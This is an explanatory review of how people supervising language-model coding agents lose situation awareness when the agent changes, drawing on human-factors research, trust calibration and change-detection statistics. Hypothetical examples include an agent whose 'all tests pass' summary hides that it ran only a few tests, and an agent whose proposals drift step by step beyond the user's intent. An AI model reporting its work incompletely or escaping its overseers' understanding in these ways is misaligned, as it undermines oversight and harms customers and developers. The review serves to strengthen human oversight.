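# Human situation awareness when overseeing language-model agents whose behaviour changes

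## Situation awareness, trust and the ways an agent changes

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have applied it to pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers and surgeons. It also applies to people who supervise language-model agents. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that uses software tools to act over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and sending messages. The supervisor sets the task, watches some of the work and answers for the result. This requires an accurate understanding of the agent, which can go out of date when the agent changes.

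A hypothetical developer maintains the payment code of an online shop, and for a month she has given small repairs to a coding agent. She describes a bug, and the agent edits the code, runs tests and writes a short summary. Before certain commands, an approval prompt asks her to allow or refuse that one action. She has learned that the agent runs the whole test suite before it reports success, and that it often makes mistakes with time zones. So she checks any edit involving dates and accepts the others after reading the summary. Over the weekend the tool updates itself, and on Monday the agent runs only the tests stored beside the files it edited. Its summary still ends "all tests pass", worded as confidently as before, and this is true of the tests it ran. On Tuesday a fault in the refund code, which the full suite would have caught, reaches customers.

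### Three levels, and three things to be aware of

The usual way to describe the developer's mistake comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a National Academies report chapter on military teams, adopts her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements in the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future. The developer read the words on the screen correctly, so she had no problem at level 1. She went wrong at level 2, where she took "all tests" to mean the full suite, and she then based her projection of a safe release on that misunderstanding.

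Each level of situation awareness is harder to achieve when the machine acts in long sequences. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for business researchers, explains how the levels change. Perception has to cover the agent's course of action as well as its end product, since an early step can commit the agent to a path before anything looks like a result. Comprehension means understanding how the agent has divided up the task and whether the parts fit together. A misreading may not surface as an error at once, but it will skew what the supervisor expects later. Projection means anticipating the agent's likely next steps, how it will trade one goal against another, such as speed against thoroughness, and whether the rules that generate its behaviour will stay the same. With older systems, a supervisor could mostly assume that they would, because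 those rules changed only when somebody deliberately altered them.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) divides situation awareness into awareness of the taskwork (the world and the system the work concerns), the agent, and the teamwork (how person and machine divide and coordinate their functions). *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) applies the same division to language-model systems for air traffic control, and includes the agent's reliability in what the supervisor must understand about it. The developer knew her payment code thoroughly but lacked awareness of the agent, and her expertise in the task did little to make up for that.

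Endsley's list of what an AI system should display roughly covers what a supervisor would need to know to be fully aware of an agent: the information it is using, how it interprets that information, its current mode and goals, how well it is performing, how able it is to handle what comes next, and the actions it is about to take. Few supervisors of any system have all of this information.

Teamwork is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the weekend update had also let the agent install software packages without an approval prompt. Nobody would then be responsible for a check the developer used to make. The National Academies argue that when responsibilities can move between person and machine, people have to actively keep track of the current division instead of treating it as fixed.

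### Present awareness and the mental model behind it

A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works and when it fails. The developer believed that the agent runs the full suite and is weak on dates, and those beliefs were part of her mental model. Her situation awareness on Monday morning was her picture of that session. Situation awareness has to be updated constantly, while a mental model changes slowly.

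The two interact because, as Endsley explains, people use their mental models to direct attention, interpret what they notice and forecast what will happen. An outdated model therefore impairs every level of situation awareness. The developer does not open the test log, because her experience has given her no reason to. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, describes an alternative theory in which expectations determine what information people look for, and what they find then revises those expectations. If the developer never looks where the contrary evidence is, she will not revise her expectations.

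Endsley, writing about AI systems that keep learning in use, warns that users may not notice when a system's logic changes or may fail to update their mental models. A deployed language model is a little different because its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, ordinarily stay fixed between releases. Much of the change therefore happens in steps, on specific dates, and could be announced.

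### Trust that is right on average

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, the act of going along with the system's output, as when a developer lets an agent's edit through. Trust influences what people intend to do, but circumstances decide whether they act on those intentions, so inferring trust from reliance can be misleading. A developer with a deadline in an hour may rely on an agent she has begun to doubt. Another may trust the agent fully and still do the job by hand, because explaining it would take longer.

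Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on a given task at a given time. Lee and See use "calibration" only for the match in overall level and name the other requirements separately. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability; when it is poor, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

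An example with invented figures shows why an accurate overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose 80% of the developer's jobs are interface repairs, which the agent gets right 98% of the time, and 20% are database changes, which it gets right 58% of the time. Overall, it succeeds on 90% of jobs. If she expects 90% on every job, her trust is right on average, but slightly too low for interface repairs and far too high for database changes. Then an update raises the success rate to 98% for database changes and lowers it to 88% for interface repairs. The overall rate is still 90%, so her trust is still right on average. But interface repairs, the most common job, now fail six times as often, and they now need closer checking than database changes.

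An update also affects the grounds for trusting an agent. Lee and See name three: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). After an update, part of the performance record comes from an earlier version, and knowledge of the process may no longer hold. An agent's visible reasoning is the text a model writes, where people can read it, while working towards an action. Its style can stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes, so it is a less reliable source of new information about process than it looks. Lee and See observe that trust with several grounds is sturdier than trust with one, which they mostly count as a strength, but sturdier trust is also slower to fall when an agent has just got worse.

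### Finding out what a supervisor knows

Situation awareness is hard to measure, partly because researchers disagree about what it is. Moens and colleagues quote one critic who considers it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and other critics object that dividing it into three levels is inaccurate because seeing and interpreting overlap. The reviews that Moens and colleagues cover draw on at least 477 studies and 38 measuring tools.

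The best-supported tool for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, asks what is happening, what it means and what will come next, and compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. For the developer, the questions might be which tests the agent has run since its last edit, what a pass on those tests rules out, and what the agent will do if the refund test fails. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. A method that asks questions while the task continues detected one 64% of the time. There is much less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores, and the reviews disagree about whether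 the freezes disturb the work. Another worry with agents is that asking which tests have run will prompt the developer to keep checking the test log afterwards.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy but gives poor results. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between self-rated and objectively measured awareness. She carried out that analysis herself and also devised SAGAT, so she has a stake in the result, but the explanations for it are plausible. According to Moens and colleagues, self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and are also influenced by outcomes, so people who did well rate their awareness highly even when it was low. People also can't take into account information they don't know is missing. Hildebrandt cites an older finding that operators involved in accidents often hadn't recognised that their own awareness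 had slipped.

Performance, the remaining option, is a poor stand-in for awareness because the two don't always match. If the agent's edit had happened to contain no fault, nothing would have gone wrong on Tuesday, but the supervisor's picture would have been just as wrong. The two are generally linked, and the National Academies cite a meta-analysis that identified 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. But performance also depends on luck, skill and the difficulty of the job, so a good result in one session is weak evidence about what the supervisor understood.

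### Where the change comes from

An agent consists of a model and its harness, the software around the model, which includes its instructions, memory, tools and effort settings. Lou and colleagues write that the same agent can behave differently from one occasion to the next, sometimes without the user's awareness, for reasons that include model updates, altered instructions and safety policies, wider tool access and accumulated memory. Routing between models, new kinds of task and chance can also change its behaviour. How much notice a supervisor gets depends on the product, but some kinds of change are more likely to come with notice than others because of how they happen.

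Vendors are more likely to announce new weights than any other change, because a new model usually has a new name. A tool set to use "the latest version" may still switch models without the developer choosing it. Announcements also tend to focus on improvements, and the vendor cannot list the regressions the developer needs to know about, which are the cases in her code base that the earlier version handled correctly and the new one does not.

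Changes to the harness can be small, frequent and easy to miss. The developer's trouble came from a new instruction about tests in the harness, while the model stayed the same. Software on her own machine often comes with release notes, and if she had read them carefully she might have found a line about faster test runs. Instructions stored on the vendor's servers can change without a new version number appearing on her machine.

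With routing, the service sends a request to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one when demand is high or a more restricted one when a safety filter is triggered. Only some products label each answer with the model that produced it. The switch may last for a single request, so by the time the overseer investigates, the usual model is back and behaves as she remembers.

An agent's behaviour can change without any action by the vendor as context accumulates. During a long session, the model works from a growing body of text that includes instructions, file contents and the results of earlier steps. When the text outgrows what the model can take in, the harness may summarise or drop the older parts, so an instruction given in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. Notes saved from one session can also carry over into the next. The developer supplied much of this material and can often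 open it, but the system may not alert her when it starts to change what the agent does. Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts, whether it builds up within one session or appears across versions.

When the overseer gives the agent a new kind of task, the agent itself does not change, but it shows habits she has never seen. This happens, for example, when she asks it to reorganise a database instead of fixing a button. She knows the task is new because she set it, but she has no sign that her experience with the agent has stopped applying.

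An agent's behaviour also varies randomly between runs. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one at random. Two runs from the same starting point can diverge early and end with quite different edits. No one can announce these differences in advance, and they make every other change harder to detect, because a single odd run may be due to chance.

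In the invented example from before, interface repairs used to fail 2% of the time and now fail 12% of the time. If jobs are independent, the developer's chance of seeing ten clean jobs in a row was 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. After this serious deterioration it is still 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. She would need 24 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the old version would have had a 38% chance of producing at least one in the same number of jobs. This assumes that she recognises every failure when it happens. A supervisor who is out of the loop, no longer following the work closely enough to notice a fault and take over, will need longer.

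### The question in testable form

An experimenter can change an agent at a known moment and measure how long the supervisor takes to notice the change, understand it, and adjust how much they rely on the agent.

The experimenter counts a change as noticed when the overseer first reports a difference or goes to look for one. The experiment needs some sessions in which nothing changes, because otherwise a person who suspects a change in every session will appear to notice very quickly. To measure understanding, the experimenter can pause the task and ask the overseer what is different and which jobs it affects. To measure reliance, the experimenter has to count how much of the agent's output the overseer accepts without checking, separately for each kind of job, and compare it with the agent's reliability after the change.

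The steps need not come in that order, or come at all. For a month after the refund fault, the developer may read every line the agent writes, including the database work it now does well. She then relies on the agent less without understanding how it has changed, and on some jobs she should be relying on it more. Lee and See call such rejection of a capable system disuse. To detect it, a fair test must include changes that improve the agent. They also note that in several studies some people's trust followed the automation's capability closely while other people's barely moved. An average delay could therefore describe nobody in the sample. The delay should be measured in the agent's actions as well as in hours, because 24 jobs might take a fortnight at the developer's present pace, or a single morning if she runs a dozen agents side by side.

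## What theory predicts about supervising a partner that changes

Researchers developed most of the theory of supervising machines before language-model agents existed. They wanted to explain why a person watching a control system that behaved the same way for years and occasionally failed so often did not step in. Their arguments give several reasons to expect supervisors to respond long after an agent changes, but the premises fit some agents better than others.

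### A watcher with little to do

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the best-known of these arguments, is about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Automation erodes the skill and knowledge the operator needs for both. Skill fades without practice. Operators also need time to build a feel for the current state of the process, and in manual plants they would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to do so. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no such preparation. They also take over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual when lack of practice may have reduced it.

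Watching for rare problems is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals over time. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when it stops working. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have the same weakness as logs, since a person can click "allow" without taking in the command.

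Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information and working faster, the operator can't check those decisions by making them again. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she calls "an impossible task".

That claim assumes that checking a decision takes the same ability as making it. In software, checking often takes much less. The developer in the earlier example can run the full test suite in minutes, whether or not she could have written the fix herself. Bainbridge's claim is more convincing where no such test exists, for instance when an agent chooses a database design that has to suit the business in three years. The half-hour limit applies to people watching a nearly static display, which is a different job from reading a summary every twenty minutes, as a developer might. Bainbridge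 was mainly worried about processes that nobody can simply stop. Where a process can be shut down easily and with little loss, as many coding agents can, she recommends doing it automatically.

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* updates the argument with what she calls the automation conundrum. The more functions people automate, and the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She attributes this to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency (checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants) and a loss of mental engagement with the work, which together put the supervisor out of the loop. If she is right, supervisors become less prepared for a decline in an agent's performance as the agent improves.

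In an invented example, an agent gets 20 jobs in 1,000 wrong and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so 4 get through. The agent improves until it gets only 2 in 1,000 wrong. The supervisor relaxes and now catches just 20% of errors, but fewer than 2 get through, so customers are still better off. Then an update returns the agent to its old error rate. Until the supervisor checks more carefully again, 16 errors in every 1,000 jobs get through, four times as many as at the start. The conundrum therefore gives little reason to avoid reliable agents, but more reason to avoid agents whose reliability can fall without warning.

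A supervisor who rarely checks an agent may be using her time sensibly. Lee and See describe a proposal by the psychologist Neville Moray that infrequent monitoring can be optimal, because the best rate of checking balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. But an unnoticed update can change that probability while she goes on checking at the old rate. Lee and See also report that people caught almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that competing work causes many of the missed failures.

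### Trust that lags behind the machine

In Lee and See's account, people rely on a system they trust, and using it shows them how it performs, which changes their trust. When trust is high, people may monitor the system less, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. People with little trust stop using the system and so get little new evidence about it.

The loop is especially hard to escape with automation that carries out actions. A person can observe a target-highlighting system without relying on it, but can observe a pump controller only by letting it run the pump. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when such automation improves. Most work by coding agents also consists of carrying out actions. The account therefore predicts delays in noticing both declines and improvements. A supervisor may overlook a decline in an agent she trusts, and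 she may never discover an improvement in one she has stopped using.

Trust also has inertia. In experiments with a simulated plant, a first-order differential equation described how operators' trust changed over time, and the time-series model built on it accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in their patterns of reliance. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

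where T is trust, C is the level of trust that the system's observed performance would justify, and τ is a time constant that says how fast the person adjusts. After a sudden change in C, the gap between the two shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. About 37% of it remains after one time constant and 5% after three. If the developer's time constant were ten working days and the vendor altered the harness every ten working days, more than a third of each gap would still be there when the next change arrived. And C depends on the performance she observes, so checking fewer edits would slow her down further.

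Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, because people can work around a constant error. The developer worked around one when she checked every edit that involved dates. Suppose an update fixes the agent's trouble with time zones but introduces occasional rounding errors in prices. The agent may make fewer mistakes overall, but her date checks won't catch the new ones, which she doesn't know about.

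The inertia account has weak points. It comes from operators who could see the plant's output continuously, which is more feedback than most people get about an agent. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which trust dropped quickly once performance declined, so the time constant probably varies a good deal with the task and the person. The equation also describes how trust follows experience, but one remark from a colleague might change trust more than a week of experience would.

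### Why a more capable system can be harder to know

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* takes its title from Bainbridge and adds five ironies that Endsley considers particular to AI. One is that AI is still not very intelligent. She based it on systems such as the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she described as only able to rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words, and later models have made that description obsolete. The other four do not depend on AI being unintelligent, and concern what happens to people as AI becomes more capable:

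- The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less able people are to understand it.
- The more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. People take more care when they sense that their own awareness is poor, but they are bad at sensing this.
- The more intelligent the AI, the more obscure it is, and the harder it is for people to see its limits and biases and to decide when to use it.
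- The more natural the AI's communication, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. Fluent prose leaves out cues they would normally use, such as where a piece of information came from, how old it is and whether other data conflict with it.

The irony about adaptive systems bears most directly on changing agents. Nobody can read the working rules of a machine-learning system off its design, so users have to infer them from experience, and they often get them wrong. Endsley cites research in which people formed highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and resisted correction. When the system changes, users' experience is of the old version, but they keep the habits they formed with it. The irony about limits adds another obstacle, because people start from an AI's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree, rather than judging its output independently. For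 example, a developer who reads "all tests pass" before she opens the edit starts her review from the agent's conclusion.

Endsley states this as a general rule, but there are reasons to doubt that it always holds. She supports it with research on opaque automation and poor mental models, and reports no experiment that varies only how adaptive a system is. Some improvements make a system easier to understand. If an update fixes the agent's trouble with dates, for example, the developer has one fewer exception to remember. A more capable agent may also be better at explaining what it did, which helps if the explanation is accurate. Endsley herself says in *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, that people are poor at guessing how such systems behave, especially when the systems change over time, but that this matters little when the system is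 recommending a film.

Endsley concludes that training has to recur. She notes in her 2019 conference slides, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, that developers may update learning systems daily, weekly or monthly, and warns that one "can't just train once and be done". In 2023 she recommended refresher training as the AI's capabilities change and tests with human users before each new deployment. Bainbridge had already suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give people so little practice. An agent that improves and changes every month would need that investment repeatedly.

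Training also can't cover regressions that nobody has found yet. Bainbridge faced a similar problem with faults that plant designers had not foreseen, and she proposed giving operators practice in general problem-solving strategies. For the developer, that might mean that after each update she reruns a few old jobs whose correct results she knows, and reads the agent's full log on the next few new jobs.

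The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the effect of change on supervisors among its open research questions. The committee wanted studies of situation awareness to consider learning-enabled systems as well as static ones. It also asked which methods would best help people understand changes in a system's performance or actions when the system adapts to its human partner.

### Agreement that hides divergence

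Lou and colleagues argue that with open-ended agents, repeated updating may widen a disagreement that doesn't show in either side's messages. Theories of teamwork, by contrast, generally assume that partners who keep working together notice and correct their misunderstandings and end up with a better shared picture.

In a hypothetical case, the developer asks an agent to make the shop's checkout page faster. It proposes storing prices for a minute instead of looking them up each time, and she approves. The harness saves a note that she cares about speed. The agent then proposes storing stock levels, then discounts, then prices again, this time for a whole day. She compares each proposal with the one before it, so each looks like a small, sensible step. After eight rounds with no apparent disagreement between her and the agent, the page is very fast, but some customers are paying yesterday's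 price.

Several processes that Lou and colleagues describe apply here. The agent can revise its plan faster than the supervisor can follow, and its early steps limit what is possible later. Each intermediate result makes sense on its own, so nothing prompts her to question the direction. Her approvals influence what the agent does next, but they were responses to its earlier proposals, so the exchange keeps confirming itself. The commentary calls this feedback endogeneity. Earlier corrections can also stop applying when the agent's priorities shift, as they might after an update to its instructions. The commentary calls the result oversight decoupling, in which the supervisor knows the state of the task but has lost track of the policy driving it.

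Lou and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they present no data. They write mostly about what may happen and turn each claim into a research question, so the commentary doesn't show how common or how large such divergence is. The argument also depends on a fairly closed loop. The loop would break if a customer complained, if an automatic test compared the price charged with the price listed, or if the person routinely compared each new version with the original request instead of the previous version. Lou and colleagues suggest something close to this last check. They would require a person to authorise the agent again before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or hands subtasks to other systems.

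Lou and colleagues use the term "projection congruence" for how closely a person and an agent anticipate the same future steps and give the same weight to competing goals. To test the theory, researchers could repeatedly ask the developer what the agent will do next and compare her answers with what it does. If her predictions got worse over many rounds while she went on approving everything, that would support the theory. Steady improvement would support the older view of teamwork.

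### The shortest possible delay

Even a supervisor who never tired, never misplaced her trust and remembered every error would need time to distinguish a real change in the agent's behaviour from a run of bad luck. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), is to minimise the average delay in detecting a change for a given limit on false alarms.

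The standard method for detecting a change is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time* (Moustakides, 2004) credits the procedure to a 1954 paper by Page, and the worst-case standard by which statisticians judge such methods to Lorden. Lorden and Moustakides showed that no other procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter expected delay in the worst case (TU Berlin, *CUSUM and Change Detection*).

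The following calculation is original and uses invented error rates. An agent's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. Each time the supervisor checks an action, she divides the probability of the result at the new rate by its probability at the old rate and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. An error adds ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10, and a correct action adds ln(0.94/0.98), or about −0.042. The score never goes below zero, and she raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold.

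As long as the agent errs 2% of the time, the score tends to fall back towards zero. After the change, it rises by an average amount per check of

I = 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

This is the information per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error rates. Let A be the average number of checks she wants between false alarms. A threshold of ln(A) is high enough to guarantee that. Climbing to it from zero at a rate of I per check takes roughly

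delay ≈ ln(A) / I

With A = 1,000, the delay is 6.91/0.0267, or about 260 checked actions. If she checks one action in ten, the agent takes about 2,600 actions in that time. If she also misses half the errors in the actions she checks, the rates she sees are 1% and 3%, I falls to about 0.0132, and the delay grows to about 5,200 actions in total. At an error rate of 6%, the agent makes more than 300 errors during that delay.

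The formula is accurate only when A is very large, and here it overestimates the delay. A threshold of ln(1,000) would make false alarms much rarer than one per 1,000 checks, so she could set it lower and react sooner. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that corrected approximations by the statistician David Siegmund are fairly accurate for small changes. Such a correction cuts the calculated delay by two thirds or more.

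| What the supervisor checks | Simple formula | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, catching every error | 260 actions | about 80 actions |
| One action in ten, catching every error | 2,600 actions | about 800 actions |
| One action in ten, missing half the errors | 5,200 actions | about 1,200 actions |

Even the corrected figures are long compared with the time between updates. If an agent takes 100 actions a day, a perfect scorekeeper who checks one action in ten could expect to take eight days to notice that the agent's error rate has tripled. A real supervisor doesn't keep such a score and will usually take longer.

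The calculation also makes three generous assumptions. It assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads an instruction may make the same mistake in ten files, and those ten errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. It assumes that the supervisor learns promptly whether each checked action was right, but some faults take weeks to surface. Finally, it assumes that she knows both error rates in advance. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) addresses the harder, more realistic case in which she doesn't know the starting rate. If she has found four errors in 200 checked actions, her best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%, which makes a rise to 6% difficult to recognise.

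### Changes that are easier to notice

Larger changes show up much faster. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 50%, each check carries almost fifty times as much information, and the simple formula gives a delay of five or six checks. Bainbridge likewise thought catastrophic failures were relatively easy to identify, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She worried more about control systems that compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. An agent that retries a failing step until it works can hide a fault in the same way, because the final result looks normal and only the number of attempts rises.

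A change in behaviour can be obvious even when it has little effect on the error rate. The developer would have needed many jobs to discover the narrower test runs by counting faults in the finished code. If the summary had included "12 of 4,000 tests run", she could have seen the change on the first job. The calculation therefore applies to a supervisor who sees only whether outcomes are right or wrong. A display of what the agent did may let her notice a change much sooner, provided it shows what changed and she looks at it.

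People can also be told that the agent has changed. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can allow for it. The developer would have learned more from reading in a release note that the agent now runs only nearby tests than she could from checking hundreds of edits. Even a vague notice that something has changed is useful, because she can then check every action for a few days instead of one in ten, which by the simple formula cuts the delay from 2,600 actions to 260. But notices that come too often may go unread, much as Bainbridge feared that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators instead of helping them.

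Supervisors can also pool their findings. If twenty developers use the same agent for similar work and record their checks in one place, each needs to do only 13 of the 260 checks. This works only if they all use the same version with the same settings, which is hard to confirm when a vendor releases changes to some customers before others.

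## Laboratory experiments with conventional automation

Experimenters in a laboratory plant the faults, so they know which ones a person missed and how long the person took to find the others. Since the early 1990s, they have used simulated cockpits, control rooms and navigation tasks to test parts of the theory of supervision. The automation in these experiments was simple and followed fixed rules, but several of the experiments recreate the developer's position, in which a person with other work to do relies on a system that goes wrong after behaving steadily for a while.

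### A steady record and missed faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a PC. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

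After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than participants with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, the difference disappeared and participants caught failures very efficiently, which fits Lee and See's point about competing work.

Variation probably helped partly because people saw the routine's misses, which gave them a reason to look at the gauges. That can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the constant group had a steadily poor routine and also saw plenty of misses. The changes in reliability may also have kept people from settling on a fixed idea of how often to look.

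The experiment did not include a long steady run followed by a change, but its result suggests why that pattern is dangerous. A steady run gives the supervisor good grounds for checking lightly. If an agent completes 300 independent jobs without a failure, then by the rule of three its failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. But after an unannounced update, the supervisor keeps checking lightly without good grounds, because those jobs are evidence only about the version that did them.

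The psychologist Christopher Wickens uses the term "black swan" for a failure so rare that the user has never seen one and doesn't expect to. His conference slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, give the example of a failure with a probability of 0.1%. If each use carries that risk independently, about 90% of people who use the system 100 times will never see it fail. People often miss the first failure of automation and are better at catching later ones. Most experiments put several failures into one session, so their average detection rates probably overstate how likely a supervisor is to notice a first failure.

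Complacency and the vigilance decrement both lead to missed faults, but for different reasons. The vigilance decrement depends on time spent watching, and researchers have found it in people who monitor semi-automated trains and industrial processes or watch computer networks for intrusions. Complacency depends on what the automation has done so far and on what else the person has to do. Shorter watches should help with the vigilance decrement, but they would do little for an alert developer who reads each summary and never opens the log.

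### Taking over when the automation stops

A supervisor who notices a fault may then have to do the work herself. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied this using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies rules its designers have written in advance. After the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control the person had kept while the system was working.

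Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and poorer feedback from the system. They concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who plans a route has to compare the alternatives and so learns why the rejected ones are worse, while someone who reads a recommended route only has to decide whether it looks acceptable. Similarly, when the developer reads an agent's finished edit, she sees one solution and may never learn which others the agent tried, or what it assumed when it rejected them.

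### More automation, better routine work and worse recovery

Later experiments compared several degrees of automation. The degree rises when automation does more of a given stage of the work, or when it takes on a later stage. The usual stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The experimental paper *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives alarms as an example. A master alarm that signals only that something is wrong has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the alarm identifies the specific problem, and higher still if the system also recommends a response. For coding tools, the equivalent stages might be listing the failing tests, explaining the cause, proposing an edit and applying it.

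Wickens and others argue that a higher degree of automation helps more while the automation works and costs more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, rest their case on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had helped to write. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. They then computed Kendall's tau, which without ties is

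τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. If recovery is significantly worse at each of three rising degrees of automation, all three pairs are in opposite orders and τ is −1. Averaging across experiments gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | As automation increases |
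|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | better |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | lower |

The benefit for routine work is well supported, but the evidence on awareness is much weaker. Five of the eleven experiments found that awareness fell, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average differs from zero with a p-value of about 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a change. In an experiment with two conditions, a significant delay of two seconds and one of two minutes both count as −1.

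The harmful effects of automation seemed to increase sharply when it went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it, and both came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis suggests that choosing an action oneself helps maintain the awareness needed to take over. The idea fits the findings of Endsley and Kiris, but with so little evidence it remains a promising hypothesis about where to keep people involved.

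Even a real trade-off doesn't mean that less automation is better. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves a time *b* on each ordinary job but costs an extra time *c* whenever the automation fails, because the supervisor recovers more slowly. If the automation fails with probability *p*, the higher degree saves time on average when

p < b / (b + c)

In an invented case, letting the agent apply its own edits saves the developer 10 minutes when a job succeeds and adds 8 hours of work when it fails. She breaks even at a failure rate of 10/490, or about 2%. She should therefore let the agent apply its edits at a failure rate of 1%, but withdraw that permission if an update raises the rate to 3%, even though she has changed nothing herself.

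### Control-room crews who did not fit the pattern

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In their 2018 paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students. These were air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel, one of which did a task outside its expertise. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found that it depended on the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may predict what happens in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

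Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The model predicts that awareness falls as the degree of automation increases, but they report that it rose. They found no effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with failures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the automation kept working. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation, or without it. The failure was a valve that did not close, and a good assistant may well help people find a fault in the plant. Wickens and colleagues wanted to see what crews would do if the procedure system became unavailable or recommended a wrong step.

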